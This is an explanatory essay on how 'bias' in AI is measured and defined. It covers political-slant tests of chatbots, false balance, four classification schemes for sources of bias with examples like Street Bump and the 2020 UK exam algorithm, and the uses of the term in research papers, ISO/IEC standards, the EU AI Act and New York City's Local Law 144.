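The *Washington Post* asked several models more than two dozen political questions and requested answers of at most 30 words. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers and 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning answers 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

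OpenAI replied that it couldn't replicate these results, and Anthropic said that people don't normally use Claude this way. The 30-word limit leaves little room for a second argument, but Gemini's answers show that one can fit. The 80% figure is compatible with OpenAI's earlier estimate of under 0.01%. Besides testing a different model, the *Post* asked only about divisive issues and counted any one-sided answer, whereas OpenAI sampled requests of all kinds, including recipes and spreadsheets.

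Schaul found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left more often. However, News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news. It found that Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted left. Forum AI scored factual accuracy separately. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained an error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. Such errors don't necessarily favour any party, and an answer can favour one even if all its facts are correct.

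All these results depend on where the tester puts the centre. Schaul counted support for single-payer healthcare as left-leaning, which is reasonable in the United States. In Denmark, where taxes already pay for nearly everyone's healthcare, the same answer would hardly distinguish the large parties. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test that used statements from Danish questionnaires for election candidates and placed models on two scales, one for economic policy and one for freedom and authority. A model can be on the left of one scale and in the middle of the other, so a single label of "left" or "right" may hide that difference.

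### Whether a model can be neutral

Both OpenAI and Anthropic treat neutrality as something a developer can work towards and measure. Anthropic borrows the Ideological Turing Test from debates between people. To pass, someone must describe an opponent's view so well that the opponent would accept the description. Good teachers and mediators can do this while holding opinions of their own. There is also evidence that users want neutrality. Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two colleagues asked 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers, and people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted.

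Many scholars argue that no political position is neutral, including the middle one. Declining to take sides tends to help whichever side is already stronger. In 1900, a chatbot that gave equal space to supporters and opponents of votes for women would have treated women's right to vote as an open question, which was itself a political stance. Developers also make political choices before the model answers anything, when they decide which subjects are controversial and which words are neutral.

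Jillian Fisher and colleagues accept this argument in a 2025 paper but maintain that neutrality is still worth aiming for. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat it as a matter of degree. A developer can approximate neutrality by having a model decline some questions, present several reasonable views, or state which view an answer takes. Users could also choose among models with different leanings. Each method has drawbacks. A refusal gives the user no information, and a user who can choose a model may choose one that agrees with everything they already think.

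The two camps are closer than they sound, since Anthropic also concedes that political bias has no agreed definition. They differ over whether anyone can rank two imperfect models without first taking a side. This sometimes seems possible. For example, a model that writes essays for both parties is more neutral than one that writes them for only one, whatever one thinks of the parties. It is much harder to say whether "undocumented immigrant" or "illegal alien" is more neutral, because each side hears the other's term as propaganda.

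Another objection is that neutrality can be the wrong aim even when a model achieves it. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

### When balance misleads

This problem arose in journalism before it arose in chatbots. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied global warming articles published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Slightly more than half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural causes explained it, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. Readers could reasonably have concluded that scientists were evenly split. This is false balance, in which equal treatment of two views creates a false belief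 about the evidence for them.

Quoting one expert from each side may obscure how much experts agree, even when readers are also told the real distribution of opinion. In experiments by the psychologist Derek Koehler, participants saw how many economists agreed or disagreed with various claims, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling the issues on which economists largely agreed from the ones on which they were divided.

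OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and Anthropic wants Claude to give several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. These limits on balance are sensible, but they shift the dispute to which viewpoints are legitimate and which questions are settled. A conservative may suspect that developers call a question settled when most of their colleagues agree about it.

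The charge of false balance is stronger for questions of fact than for questions of value. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Many readers will find that answer worse than a plain no, but it didn't misreport any evidence. Their objection is that some moral questions also have a right answer. Anyone who accepts this for conquest needs a reason not to extend it to questions such as abortion, where campaigners on both sides also believe there is a right answer.

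### Who sees the bias

Hall and his colleagues avoided defining the centre by measuring the slant that users perceive. Most people, both Republicans and Democrats, perceived a left-leaning slant in most of the models, though Republicans saw a stronger one. This agreement is better evidence of a slant than a complaint from one side would be. But the size of the measured slant still depends on who takes part. If Democrats rate an answer 1 point left of centre and Republicans rate it 3 points left, the same answer averages 2 in an evenly divided sample and 2.5 in a sample that is three-quarters Republican.

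Opponents sometimes disagree even about which side a report favours. In 1985 Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. To someone who is sure that one side is right, a report that gives both sides equal weight looks slanted. WOAI's *Biased Bots* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Vice President Vance accused developers of pushing "progressive" and "secular" views. A religious listener may consider an answer secular because it leaves out God, an omission that an atheist may not notice.

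People are also poor at noticing their own leanings. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002, after finding that people thought themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American. One explanation is that people judge others by their actions but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for an intention to be unfair, which they don't find.

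Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge (2024) tested whether the same happens with algorithms, in nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In some of them, people rated Airbnb listings using information that included user reviews and clues to the host's race. They later judged how far such features had influenced ratings that the researchers presented either as the participant's own or as those of an algorithm trained on the participant's ratings. Participants saw more bias in ratings attributed to the algorithm, even when the ratings were identical. They saw about as much bias in other participants' decisions as in the algorithm's, so people seem to judge themselves more leniently rather than single out machines.

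The decisions in these experiments concerned features such as race and age, not politics. The ratings were identical, so the extra bias that participants saw can't have been in them. The comparison doesn't show which judgement was more accurate, since people may have been too easy on themselves or too hard on the algorithm. Participants were also more willing to correct decisions for bias when they believed an algorithm had made them.

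A developer who writes the model answer for a test of objectivity is in much the same position as a participant judging their own ratings. The developer may look for an intention to favour one party, find none, and conclude that the answer is neutral. In the Ideological Turing Test, opponents judge the answer instead. They are more likely to notice a distortion of their views, but the responses of the students who watched the news from Beirut suggest that opponents will also report some distortions that aren't there.

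## Classifications of bias by where it comes from

Bias can arise without any intention to be unfair, for example from a skewed set of photographs or a misread score, and a developer who looks only for intent will miss it. Researchers have listed its possible sources. Four well-known lists are organised around different questions, so the same fault can have a different name in each.

### Four lists of sources

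Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published the oldest of the four in 1996. They set aside the neutral senses of the word and, as Stinson explains, treated bias as unfair discrimination. Their three classes depend largely on when the unfairness arises. Preexisting bias is present in society or in the designers' attitudes before they build the system. Emergent bias appears when people use the system, typically some time after the design is finished, as when written instructions reach users who can't read. Technical bias comes from the design itself. Stinson calls this class a hodgepodge. Its examples include a screen too small to show every option, a misused random-number generator, and a vague concept turned into an exact rule.

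The 2017 list in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* asks where a departure from some standard enters. Danks and London name five routes:

- Training data bias comes from examples that don't suit the intended task.
- Algorithmic focus bias comes from the information a program uses or ignores, such as a legally protected characteristic.
- Algorithmic processing bias comes from the calculation, for instance from an estimator that is biased on purpose to reduce variance.
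- Transfer context bias comes from using a system outside the setting it was built for.
- Interpretation bias comes from a person or another machine misreading the output. A surveillance program might give someone a high score because it can't tell who they are, and a guard might take the score as a sign of guilt.

Since Danks and London use "bias" as a neutral term, their list includes useful biases. For example, they think an autonomous weapon should have a rule against firing near protected historical sites, which is a processing bias.

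The third list follows a system from the world it learns about to its use. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) named six sources of harm. Their 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, added a seventh, learning bias.

The first type, historical bias, arises when the data are accurate but the world they describe leads the model to harmful results. Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of some of the people the model will serve. Careful sampling doesn't always prevent this. If 5% of a population is pregnant, even a perfect sample contains little information about pregnancy. Measurement bias comes from poor proxies, such as medical costs used as a measure of need.

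Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that need different ones. In posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, for example, researchers found that some phrases that would have seemed aggressive elsewhere were a local rapper's lyrics. Learning bias comes from training choices that widen the gaps between groups. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative tests. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two collections commonly used to test face-analysis programs, so a program could do badly on this group and still score well. Deployment bias comes from using a model for something other than its intended purpose, as when a court uses a prediction of reoffending to decide the length of a sentence.

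The fourth list comes from voluntary guidance published by NIST, the US standards agency. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) sorts biases by what produces them. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose procedures favour some groups, even if everyone involved is only following the rules. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from the way a program processes them. Human bias comes from systematic errors in the thinking of people who design or use the system. NIST says its main message is that people should look for sources of bias beyond the data and the training process.

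These three categories contain about fifty named biases, some of which are not grouped according to their original meanings. Schwartz and colleagues put "emergent" bias under the statistical and computational heading and "deployment" bias under the human one, although both terms originally concerned how people use a system. Two engineers may therefore agree that a system has an emergent bias but disagree about where to look for it.

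### Potholes and phones

Street Bump was a phone app for drivers in Boston. It used the phone's motion sensor to detect when a car hit a bump and reported the location, so that the city could decide which roads to repair. The researcher Kate Crawford pointed out in 2013 that smartphones were much more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so the city would receive more reports from those areas.

Stinson uses the app to test the 1996 classes and finds that its bias fits all three. The bias could be preexisting, because phone ownership was unequal before the app existed. It could be technical, because the app needs hardware that only some phones have. It could be emergent, because the designers expected users to have phones that many residents lacked. Stinson concludes that it is hard to say which class is right.

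The later lists are somewhat better. Hellström and colleagues call Street Bump a case of sampling bias, and Suresh and Guttag give data from smartphone apps as an example of representation bias. The other two placements in the last column follow from the definitions.

| List | What it asks | Classes | Street Bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | When did the unfairness arise? | Preexisting, technical, emergent | Any of the three |
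| 2017 | Where did the departure from a standard enter? | Training data, focus, processing, transfer context, interpretation | Training data |
| 2019, revised 2021 | Which stage of building or using the system caused the harm? | Historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation, deployment | Representation |
| 2022 | What kind of thing produced it? | Systemic, statistical and computational, human | Systemic or statistical |

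Sampling bias is only part of the explanation, because the outcome also depends on how the city uses the reports. Suppose two districts each have 10 potholes and 1,000 drivers, and every driver hits every pothole once a month. In the richer district 800 drivers have the app, and in the poorer one 200 do, so the city gets 8,000 reports a month from the first and 2,000 from the second. If it allocates repair money in proportion to reports, the richer district gets 80% of the money for half of the potholes. If it instead repairs every pothole that at least five drivers have reported, it repairs all 10 in each district.

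The reports are identical in both cases, and only the rule for using them has changed. Repairs are unequal only when the sample is uneven and the rule counts reports, so the city could fix either. Classes can therefore overlap without this being a defect, and both Danks and London and Suresh and Guttag say that their sources are not mutually exclusive. The overlap becomes a problem when someone expects to find a single cause in the list.

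### A car trained in Pittsburgh

A self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh traffic might learn the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which oncoming drivers let someone turn left in front of them when the light goes green. In most other cities, a car that relied on this custom would cause accidents.

If the company meant the car for the whole United States, Danks and London would call this a training data bias, because the examples cover only a small part of the intended territory. If the company meant it for Pittsburgh and a buyer took it to Los Angeles, the same car would have a transfer context bias. Danks and London acknowledge that the distinction between the two sources is subtle. A car intended for the United States has a transfer context bias in Britain, where people drive on the left, but if the company had intended it for the whole world, it would have a training data bias.

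So classifying this bias requires knowing what the company intended, as well as inspecting the car, its program and its data. The company may never have written its intentions down, and after an accident it may have a motive to describe them narrowly, since "transfer context bias" suggests that the buyer was at fault.

Suresh and Guttag partly avoid this by comparing the data with the population a model actually serves. Data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, whatever anyone intended, so the car in Los Angeles has a representation bias in both versions of the story. This diagnosis is probably more useful to an engineer, because the car needs examples from Los Angeles either way. But a court deciding who should pay for the damage would still want to know what the company had told the buyer.

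### Whether only data can be biased

Yann LeCun said the tool had turned Barack Obama into a white man because its data was biased. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected that people can't reduce the harms of machine learning to biased datasets. LeCun replied that he hadn't done that and was talking only about this tool. The argument became so bitter that he announced he was leaving Twitter.

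If LeCun meant only the tool, the two positions are compatible. Stinson is more interested in the view, held by many AI researchers, that the blame for bias belongs to people or data but never to algorithms. Suresh and Guttag object that LeCun's remark treated data as a fixed object, separate from the choices and history that produced it, but they don't say the remark was false.

One way to test the general view is to keep the data the same and change the training. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. The technique reduced the influence of underrepresented examples, so the model did worse on them than a model trained without it. The data can't explain this difference. Suresh and Guttag cite the result as an example of learning bias. The minority might have suffered less if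 the dataset had contained more of its members, but the gap would then have two causes, one of which is the training method.

Stinson's most abstract example is *k*-means, a standard method for sorting points into *k* clusters. It chooses *k* centres so that the points are, in total, as close as possible to their nearest centre. Mehrdad Ghadiri and colleagues showed that if the points form a large, spread-out group and a small group far away, *k*-means with two centres may put both in the large group.

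Suppose a county uses this idea to choose sites for two clinics on a long road. One community has 100 people at kilometre 0 and 100 at kilometre 10. The other has five people, all at kilometre 40. With clinics at 0 and 10, the five people each travel 30 km and nobody else travels, so the total is 150 km. If one clinic moves to kilometre 40, the larger community has to share the other, and the total rises to 1,000 km. Minimising the total therefore leaves the five without a clinic nearby.

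Every address in this example is correct and nobody is missing from the data, so if the first plan is unfair, the unfairness comes from its goal. A different goal, such as minimising the average journey of the worse-off community, would put a clinic at or near kilometre 40, because the longer average journey would then be the large community's 5 km rather than the small community's 30 km. Ghadiri and colleagues also changed the goal, and their version gives each group its own cluster. People can reasonably disagree about whether 200 residents should travel further for the sake of five.

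The Toronto school boards' alphabetical order is a real case of the same kind, since the children's surnames were correct. Stinson applies Friedman and Nissenbaum's test, under which a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good on unreasonable grounds. The good here was two weeks of school. A random order would have made as many children wait, but they wouldn't have come mostly from one ethnic group. But the rule did no harm until the boards ran short of teachers, so its bias could count as emergent as well as technical.

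### The 2020 exam grades

Britain cancelled its A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers' predicted grades are usually a little too high, so the authorities used an algorithm to bring the grades into line with earlier years. According to Stinson, pupils at fee-paying schools gained on average, while those at state schools in poor neighbourhoods lost. Some fell from A*, the highest grade, to C and lost their places at elite universities.

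Stinson thinks the biggest fault was how tightly a school's past results limited its current pupils' grades. Suppose that of every 20 pupils who take maths at a school, two usually get an A, two fail and the rest fall in between. The algorithm gives an A to the two pupils the teachers rank highest this year and fails the two they rank lowest, however good those four are at maths. If nobody at the school has ever got an A*, nobody can get one now, not even a pupil who would have come top in the country.

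Stinson argues that the unfairness came from forcing individual pupils to fit their school's record in such detail, when a grade is supposed to reflect individual achievement. Stinson does not attribute it to the data, because they included every school's results, and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' opinions. It was also reasonable to adjust for how a school's predictions had compared with its results.

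Part of the gap between schools had another cause, which supports Stinson's view. Where only a few pupils at a school took a subject, the algorithm relied on the teachers' more generous predictions, because past results from so few people are a poor guide. Private schools had more of these small classes. The rule was part of the algorithm's design and made statistical sense, but it helped pupils who were already better off.

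A defender of LeCun's slogan could still call the schools' data biased. Pupils in poor neighbourhoods had done worse in earlier years partly because they had fewer advantages, and Suresh and Guttag would call this historical bias even though every past grade was correct. But if "biased data" includes accurate records of an unequal world, the slogan is much less useful in practice, because the records contain no mistakes for an engineer to correct.

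### Location and responsibility

People often sort the causes of bias into biased data, biased algorithms and biased people. Stinson objects that this mixes two questions: where in a system the bias is, and who, if anyone, is responsible for it.

Stinson classifies the location of bias by the stage of a project at which it arises: choosing the problem, collecting data, designing the algorithm, building the model or using it. YouTube's recommendations are an example of biased design. The company optimised them for engagement, measured by clicks and viewing time, which served its advertising business better than it served viewers who wanted reliable information.

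Stinson borrows a distinction about responsibility from the philosopher Heather Douglas. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have noticed. Others cause harm on purpose, like politicians who draw electoral boundaries to weaken some people's votes. Sometimes no individual is at fault. For example, collections of photographs for training face-recognition programs lacked Black and female faces partly because computer science departments lacked Black people and women, which no single researcher caused.

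The alphabetical order shows that the two questions are independent. Three officials might each choose it. The first doesn't know that surnames are related to ethnicity or that teachers will be scarce. The second knows both and doesn't care. The third wants Chinese-Canadian children to wait. The rule and the delay are the same in each case, but the first official may be blameless and the third is a bigot. Stinson places the real school boards in a grey area, because it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen the problem.

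Stinson's clearer case of negligence is a 2016 paper by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who trained a program to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. Stinson thinks the bias lies in the choice of problem. Courts and police often make discriminatory judgements about whom to suspect and convict, so a link between faces and convictions may reflect those judgements. Wu and Zhang apparently didn't expect any harm, but Stinson thinks they should have, because the failings of similar research in the nineteenth century were well documented.

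Mixing up the two questions can also give people an excuse. Stanford Hospital's first round of COVID-19 vaccinations left out junior doctors who were treating infected patients but included senior staff who saw no patients. The hospital blamed the algorithm. Even if the fault was in the algorithm, someone had chosen it and could have checked the list.

### Choosing a remedy and choosing a standard

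Finding the source of a bias is most useful when two biases look the same. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose program misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records from more women who have had heart attacks, and the program improves. A colleague has a program that predicts which job applicants will make good laboratory technicians, and it gives women low scores. He also adds more women to the data, but the program does not improve. The first program had too few examples of women. The second had learned from people's ratings of applicants, and the added ratings contained the same prejudice.

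Suresh and Guttag explain the difference by treating each step as a function. The function *s* selects a sample from the population, *t* turns the quality of interest into a recorded label, and *h* turns the model's prediction into a decision, often with a person's help. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *t* or *h*, so it can help with heart attacks but not with prejudiced ratings. Anyone who proposes more data as a remedy is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the labels are sound.

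A bias needn't be corrected at the stage where it arises. Danks and London suggest that if engineers can't remove a bias from the data but know its size, they can build an opposite bias into the calculation. In the example of the selectors who undermark women, the program could add the 8 points back. By Danks and London's definition, each part of this system would be biased, but the system as a whole would not.

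In both of Suresh and Guttag's examples, someone had noticed a difference between men and women and decided that it shouldn't be there. The lists help with the next step, finding where the difference came from. In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies were women, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same proportion. Google changed its results to show more women. As with the image generator's surgeons, people can disagree about whether this introduced a bias or reduced one, even if they agree about where the 5% came from.

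Suresh and Guttag describe historical bias as a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model should express, so identifying it requires a judgement about what those values are. Hellström and colleagues similarly argue that judging how biased a model really is requires an idea of the world as it should be. The lists of sources of bias don't provide this idea, and people who use the same list may disagree about it.

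Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car that protects its passengers at the expense of people outside. People who think the car should count all lives equally would call this a moral bias, but those who think it may put its passengers first would call it correct behaviour. Even if an engineer traced the preference to a single line of code, they would still disagree about whether to delete that line.

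## How research papers, standards and laws use the word

Readers of AI research often have to guess what a researcher means by "bias", and the official definitions of the word conflict.

### Eighteen topics in 6,520 papers

For *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi and colleagues searched databases and conference proceedings for papers with "bias" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 16,464. They removed duplicates, older papers and papers in other languages, which left 14,355. They then kept only papers that matched at least one of 29 AI terms, such as "machine learning" or "robotics", which left 6,520.

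The researchers sorted the abstracts by topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. It treats each abstract as a mixture of topics. One abstract might draw most of its words from a topic with "clinical", "patients" and "risk", and the rest from one with "fairness", "race" and "groups". The method produced 39 topics, of which 24 were much the same in three separate runs. After looking at each topic's typical words and papers, the researchers dropped six more as incoherent or unrelated to bias.

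In the remaining 18 topics, some uses of the word have almost nothing in common. In research on brain scans, a bias field is a smooth distortion that appears mainly in images from older MRI machines. In computer vision, centre bias is people's habit of looking at the middle of a picture. Engineers copy this habit to predict where people will look. Programs that solve logic problems may use a biased random walk, which tries promising steps more often than others. Elsewhere, "bias" means discrimination by race or gender.

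Jarrahi and colleagues group the topics into four themes: algorithms, particular applications, data, and social and ethical questions. They also distinguish between a technical conception of bias, in which it means a departure from accuracy, and a sociotechnical one, in which it means a departure from equality or fairness between social groups. They associate the first two themes mainly with the technical conception and the other two mainly with the sociotechnical one, but say that the match is loose. It is very loose for the data theme, which includes the biased random walks. They remark that researchers in this area often aren't concerned with what their programs are eventually used for.

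It is also hard to use this method to infer a word's meaning from the words that appear with it. In four of the 18 topics, including those on network security and search engines, no form of "bias" is among the 20 most typical words. These topics may be better evidence of where researchers use the word than of what they mean by it. The descriptions of meaning come from people who read the 20 most relevant papers for each topic, and two readers agreed only 75% of the time on whether a topic was related to bias at all.

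The standard lists of sources of bias don't cover a neuron's bias term or the biases that engineers deliberately add to search and clustering programs. They also don't fully cover user feedback or institutional accountability, which aren't confined to one stage of building a system. Jarrahi and colleagues conclude that the lists need expanding, which seems right for feedback and accountability. But Suresh and Guttag set out to list sources of harm, so their list doesn't need to include a harmless bias that helps a random walk solve a logic problem faster.

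### Papers that don't define it

Researchers use the word for different things even within one field and one broad sense. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in programs that process written language. They excluded papers on inductive bias and media bias, so all 146 concerned social groups. Yet researchers used "racial bias" for at least three findings. Some programs placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, some gave sentences different emotional scores depending on the names in them, and some rated tweets with features of African American English as more offensive. The first two findings concern people mentioned in a text and the third concerns people who write, so correcting how a program handles names wouldn't help people whose tweets it rates as more offensive.

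Blodgett and colleagues also compared researchers' reasons for worrying about bias with what the researchers measured. In 30 papers, the reasons included unfair allocation of things such as jobs or credit, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many researchers measured stereotypes in a program's representation of words and assumed, without checking, that these would affect later uses such as résumé screening. In 23 papers, the reasons were vague or missing. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

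Five years later, Ghosh and Wilson found that few had done so. They reviewed 189 papers published over ten years at four leading venues and counted 155 (82%) without a working definition of bias. In 61 of these, researchers gave an example instead, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is male. In the other 94, researchers gave only a formula or a score. Only three papers defined bias in explicit response to Blodgett and colleagues.

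The figure of 82% is a little harsh, because a formula can be a definition. Ghosh and Wilson quote a formula that measures gender bias in image search by the difference between the numbers of images of each gender. If ten pictures show seven men and three women, dividing the difference by the total gives (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The formula specifies the bearer (the set of results), the target (one gender) and the standard (equal numbers), but gives no reason for wanting equal numbers.

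Ghosh and Wilson's review can't show whether practice has improved, because its counts are inconsistent. In one place, 94 of the 155 papers without a definition came from the last five years, and in another, 74 of 136 did. The review has firmer evidence about which groups researchers study. Gender featured in 151 of the 189 papers and race or ethnicity in 57, while caste and stuttering received very little attention. Some researchers said they studied gender because datasets with gender labels already existed. Readers who see a model described as having "low bias" therefore have reason to check whether the test covered anything besides men and women.

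### The international standard

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish voluntary technical standards. They define bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison to others", as quoted in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*.

The word "systematic" rules out a single odd result. A note to the definition includes predictions and representations as well as decisions under "treatment", so a stereotyped picture can count. The definition covers objects as well as people and does not require the difference to be unfair or mistaken, so a program that sorts apples from cucumbers is biased in this sense.

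The last four words make equal treatment the standard. Suppose a tool underestimates every applicant's ability by 10 points. A statistician would call its estimates biased, but the tool treats all applicants alike, so it has no bias by the ISO/IEC definition. Yet ISO/IEC's 2021 technical report, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, lists "statistical bias" as a kind of data bias. Either the report uses that term more narrowly than statisticians do, or the term doesn't fit the ISO/IEC definition of bias.

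Because the definition also covers useful differences, the report distinguishes "desired bias", which a system needs to meet its objectives, from "unwanted bias", which isn't part of those objectives. The law firm Michalsons quotes the passage, and ISO/IEC (2024) uses "unwanted bias" in the title of a later document on how to treat it. The word "unwanted" now expresses the criticism, but whether a bias is unwanted depends on the system's objectives. A bank's preference for applicants who can repay would be acceptable by this standard, and so would a preference for men if a department had built MatGPT to keep women out.

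Smith (2023) points out in *Operationalising AI bias standards* that the report does discuss unwanted bias in the context of fairness. The report also lists several fairness measures that would expose such a department. But a system usually can't satisfy all of these measures at once, so someone still has to choose among them.

### Two bearers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier systems, uses "bias" without defining it. Article 10 applies the word to data. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, must examine their datasets for biases likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take measures against any they find.

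The Act thus covers biases based on their likely consequences, not all of which involve unequal treatment. If a faulty sensor recorded every patient's oxygen level as too high, a medical program trained on its readings could endanger all patients equally. Article 10 would cover that bias, although it falls outside the ISO/IEC definition.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies the word "bias" to people. People who oversee high-risk systems must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Even a perfect dataset would not prevent this, and awareness may not either, since people can underestimate a model's influence on them.

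Checking for bias can require sensitive data. For example, a developer can't compare results across ethnic groups without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity, and EU law normally restricts the use of such data. Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act makes an exception where using it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system.

As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to comply with Articles 10 and 14. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the start date for systems in listed areas such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The start date for high-risk systems built into products is August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary technical standards before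 the rules apply. Those standards may determine what companies must do in practice about "bias", which the Act doesn't define.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 turns bias into a number. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a "bias audit" within the past year, and must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires the audit to calculate a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. The auditor then compares each rate with the highest one:

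impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

If a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

The audit must also cover combinations of sex and race, as ADP TotalSource (2026) notes. An invented example shows why:

| Category | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
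|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.50 |
| White men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.50 |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |

Here the tool advances 45% of men, of women, of Black applicants and of white applicants. Auditing sex and race separately would give a ratio of 1.00 for every group.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. This measure can miss differences among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 25 applicants, and these are 20 men and 5 women, the interview rates are 20% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

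A commenter in the department's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit equates bias with any difference between groups in scores or categories. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified for a job. If a tool picks exactly the qualified people, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.80. If it picks 50 men and 50 women at random, the ratio is 1.00. The objection is sound if people use the ratio to decide whether a tool is fair, but weaker if they treat a low ratio as a reason to find out why the rates differ.

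The city's law is closer to the second approach because it sets no minimum ratio. Under federal guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths is generally evidence of adverse impact, but under city guidance employers don't have to act on an audit's result, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. New York State's discrimination law is more demanding, because an employer may have to show that a practice with unequal effects is related to the job and necessary for the business. An employer can therefore comply with the city's law and still publish a ratio that helps a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim.

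Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed Local Law 144 among the rules facing employers in August 2026, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller judged its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. An employer that also supplies language models to the federal government faces rules in which "unbiased" means politically neutral.

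### When a court and an expert mean different things

Emory and Grossman wrote their primer because lawyers, judges and engineers have to discuss AI systems together. They distinguish three meanings of "bias": a tendency towards an intended result, a statistical error, and unlawful or unfair discrimination. An expert who calls a document-review program biased towards relevant documents may mean only that it works, but calling the lawyers who labelled its training examples biased is a criticism. Reviewers who receive batches with almost no relevant documents tend to mark some as relevant anyway, because finding none makes them feel they aren't doing their job.

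Suppose a woman sues over a hiring tool that predicts supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors rate women 8 points too low. The company's expert testifies that the model is unbiased because its predictions match the ratings on average for both men and women. That may be true in the statistical sense, but a judge could take it to mean that the tool doesn't discriminate. If her lawyer then asks an engineer whether the model contains biases, the engineer might say yes, meaning the constants in its neurons, and the judge could mistake this for an admission of discrimination.

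"Debiased" is just as easy to misunderstand. US courts recognise disparate treatment, which means deliberately disadvantaging a protected group, and disparate impact, which means a seemingly neutral practice has a discriminatory effect. A developer who raises one group's scores may reduce disparate impact but expose the company to a claim of disparate treatment. Emory and Grossman cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* as a limit on such corrections. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination.

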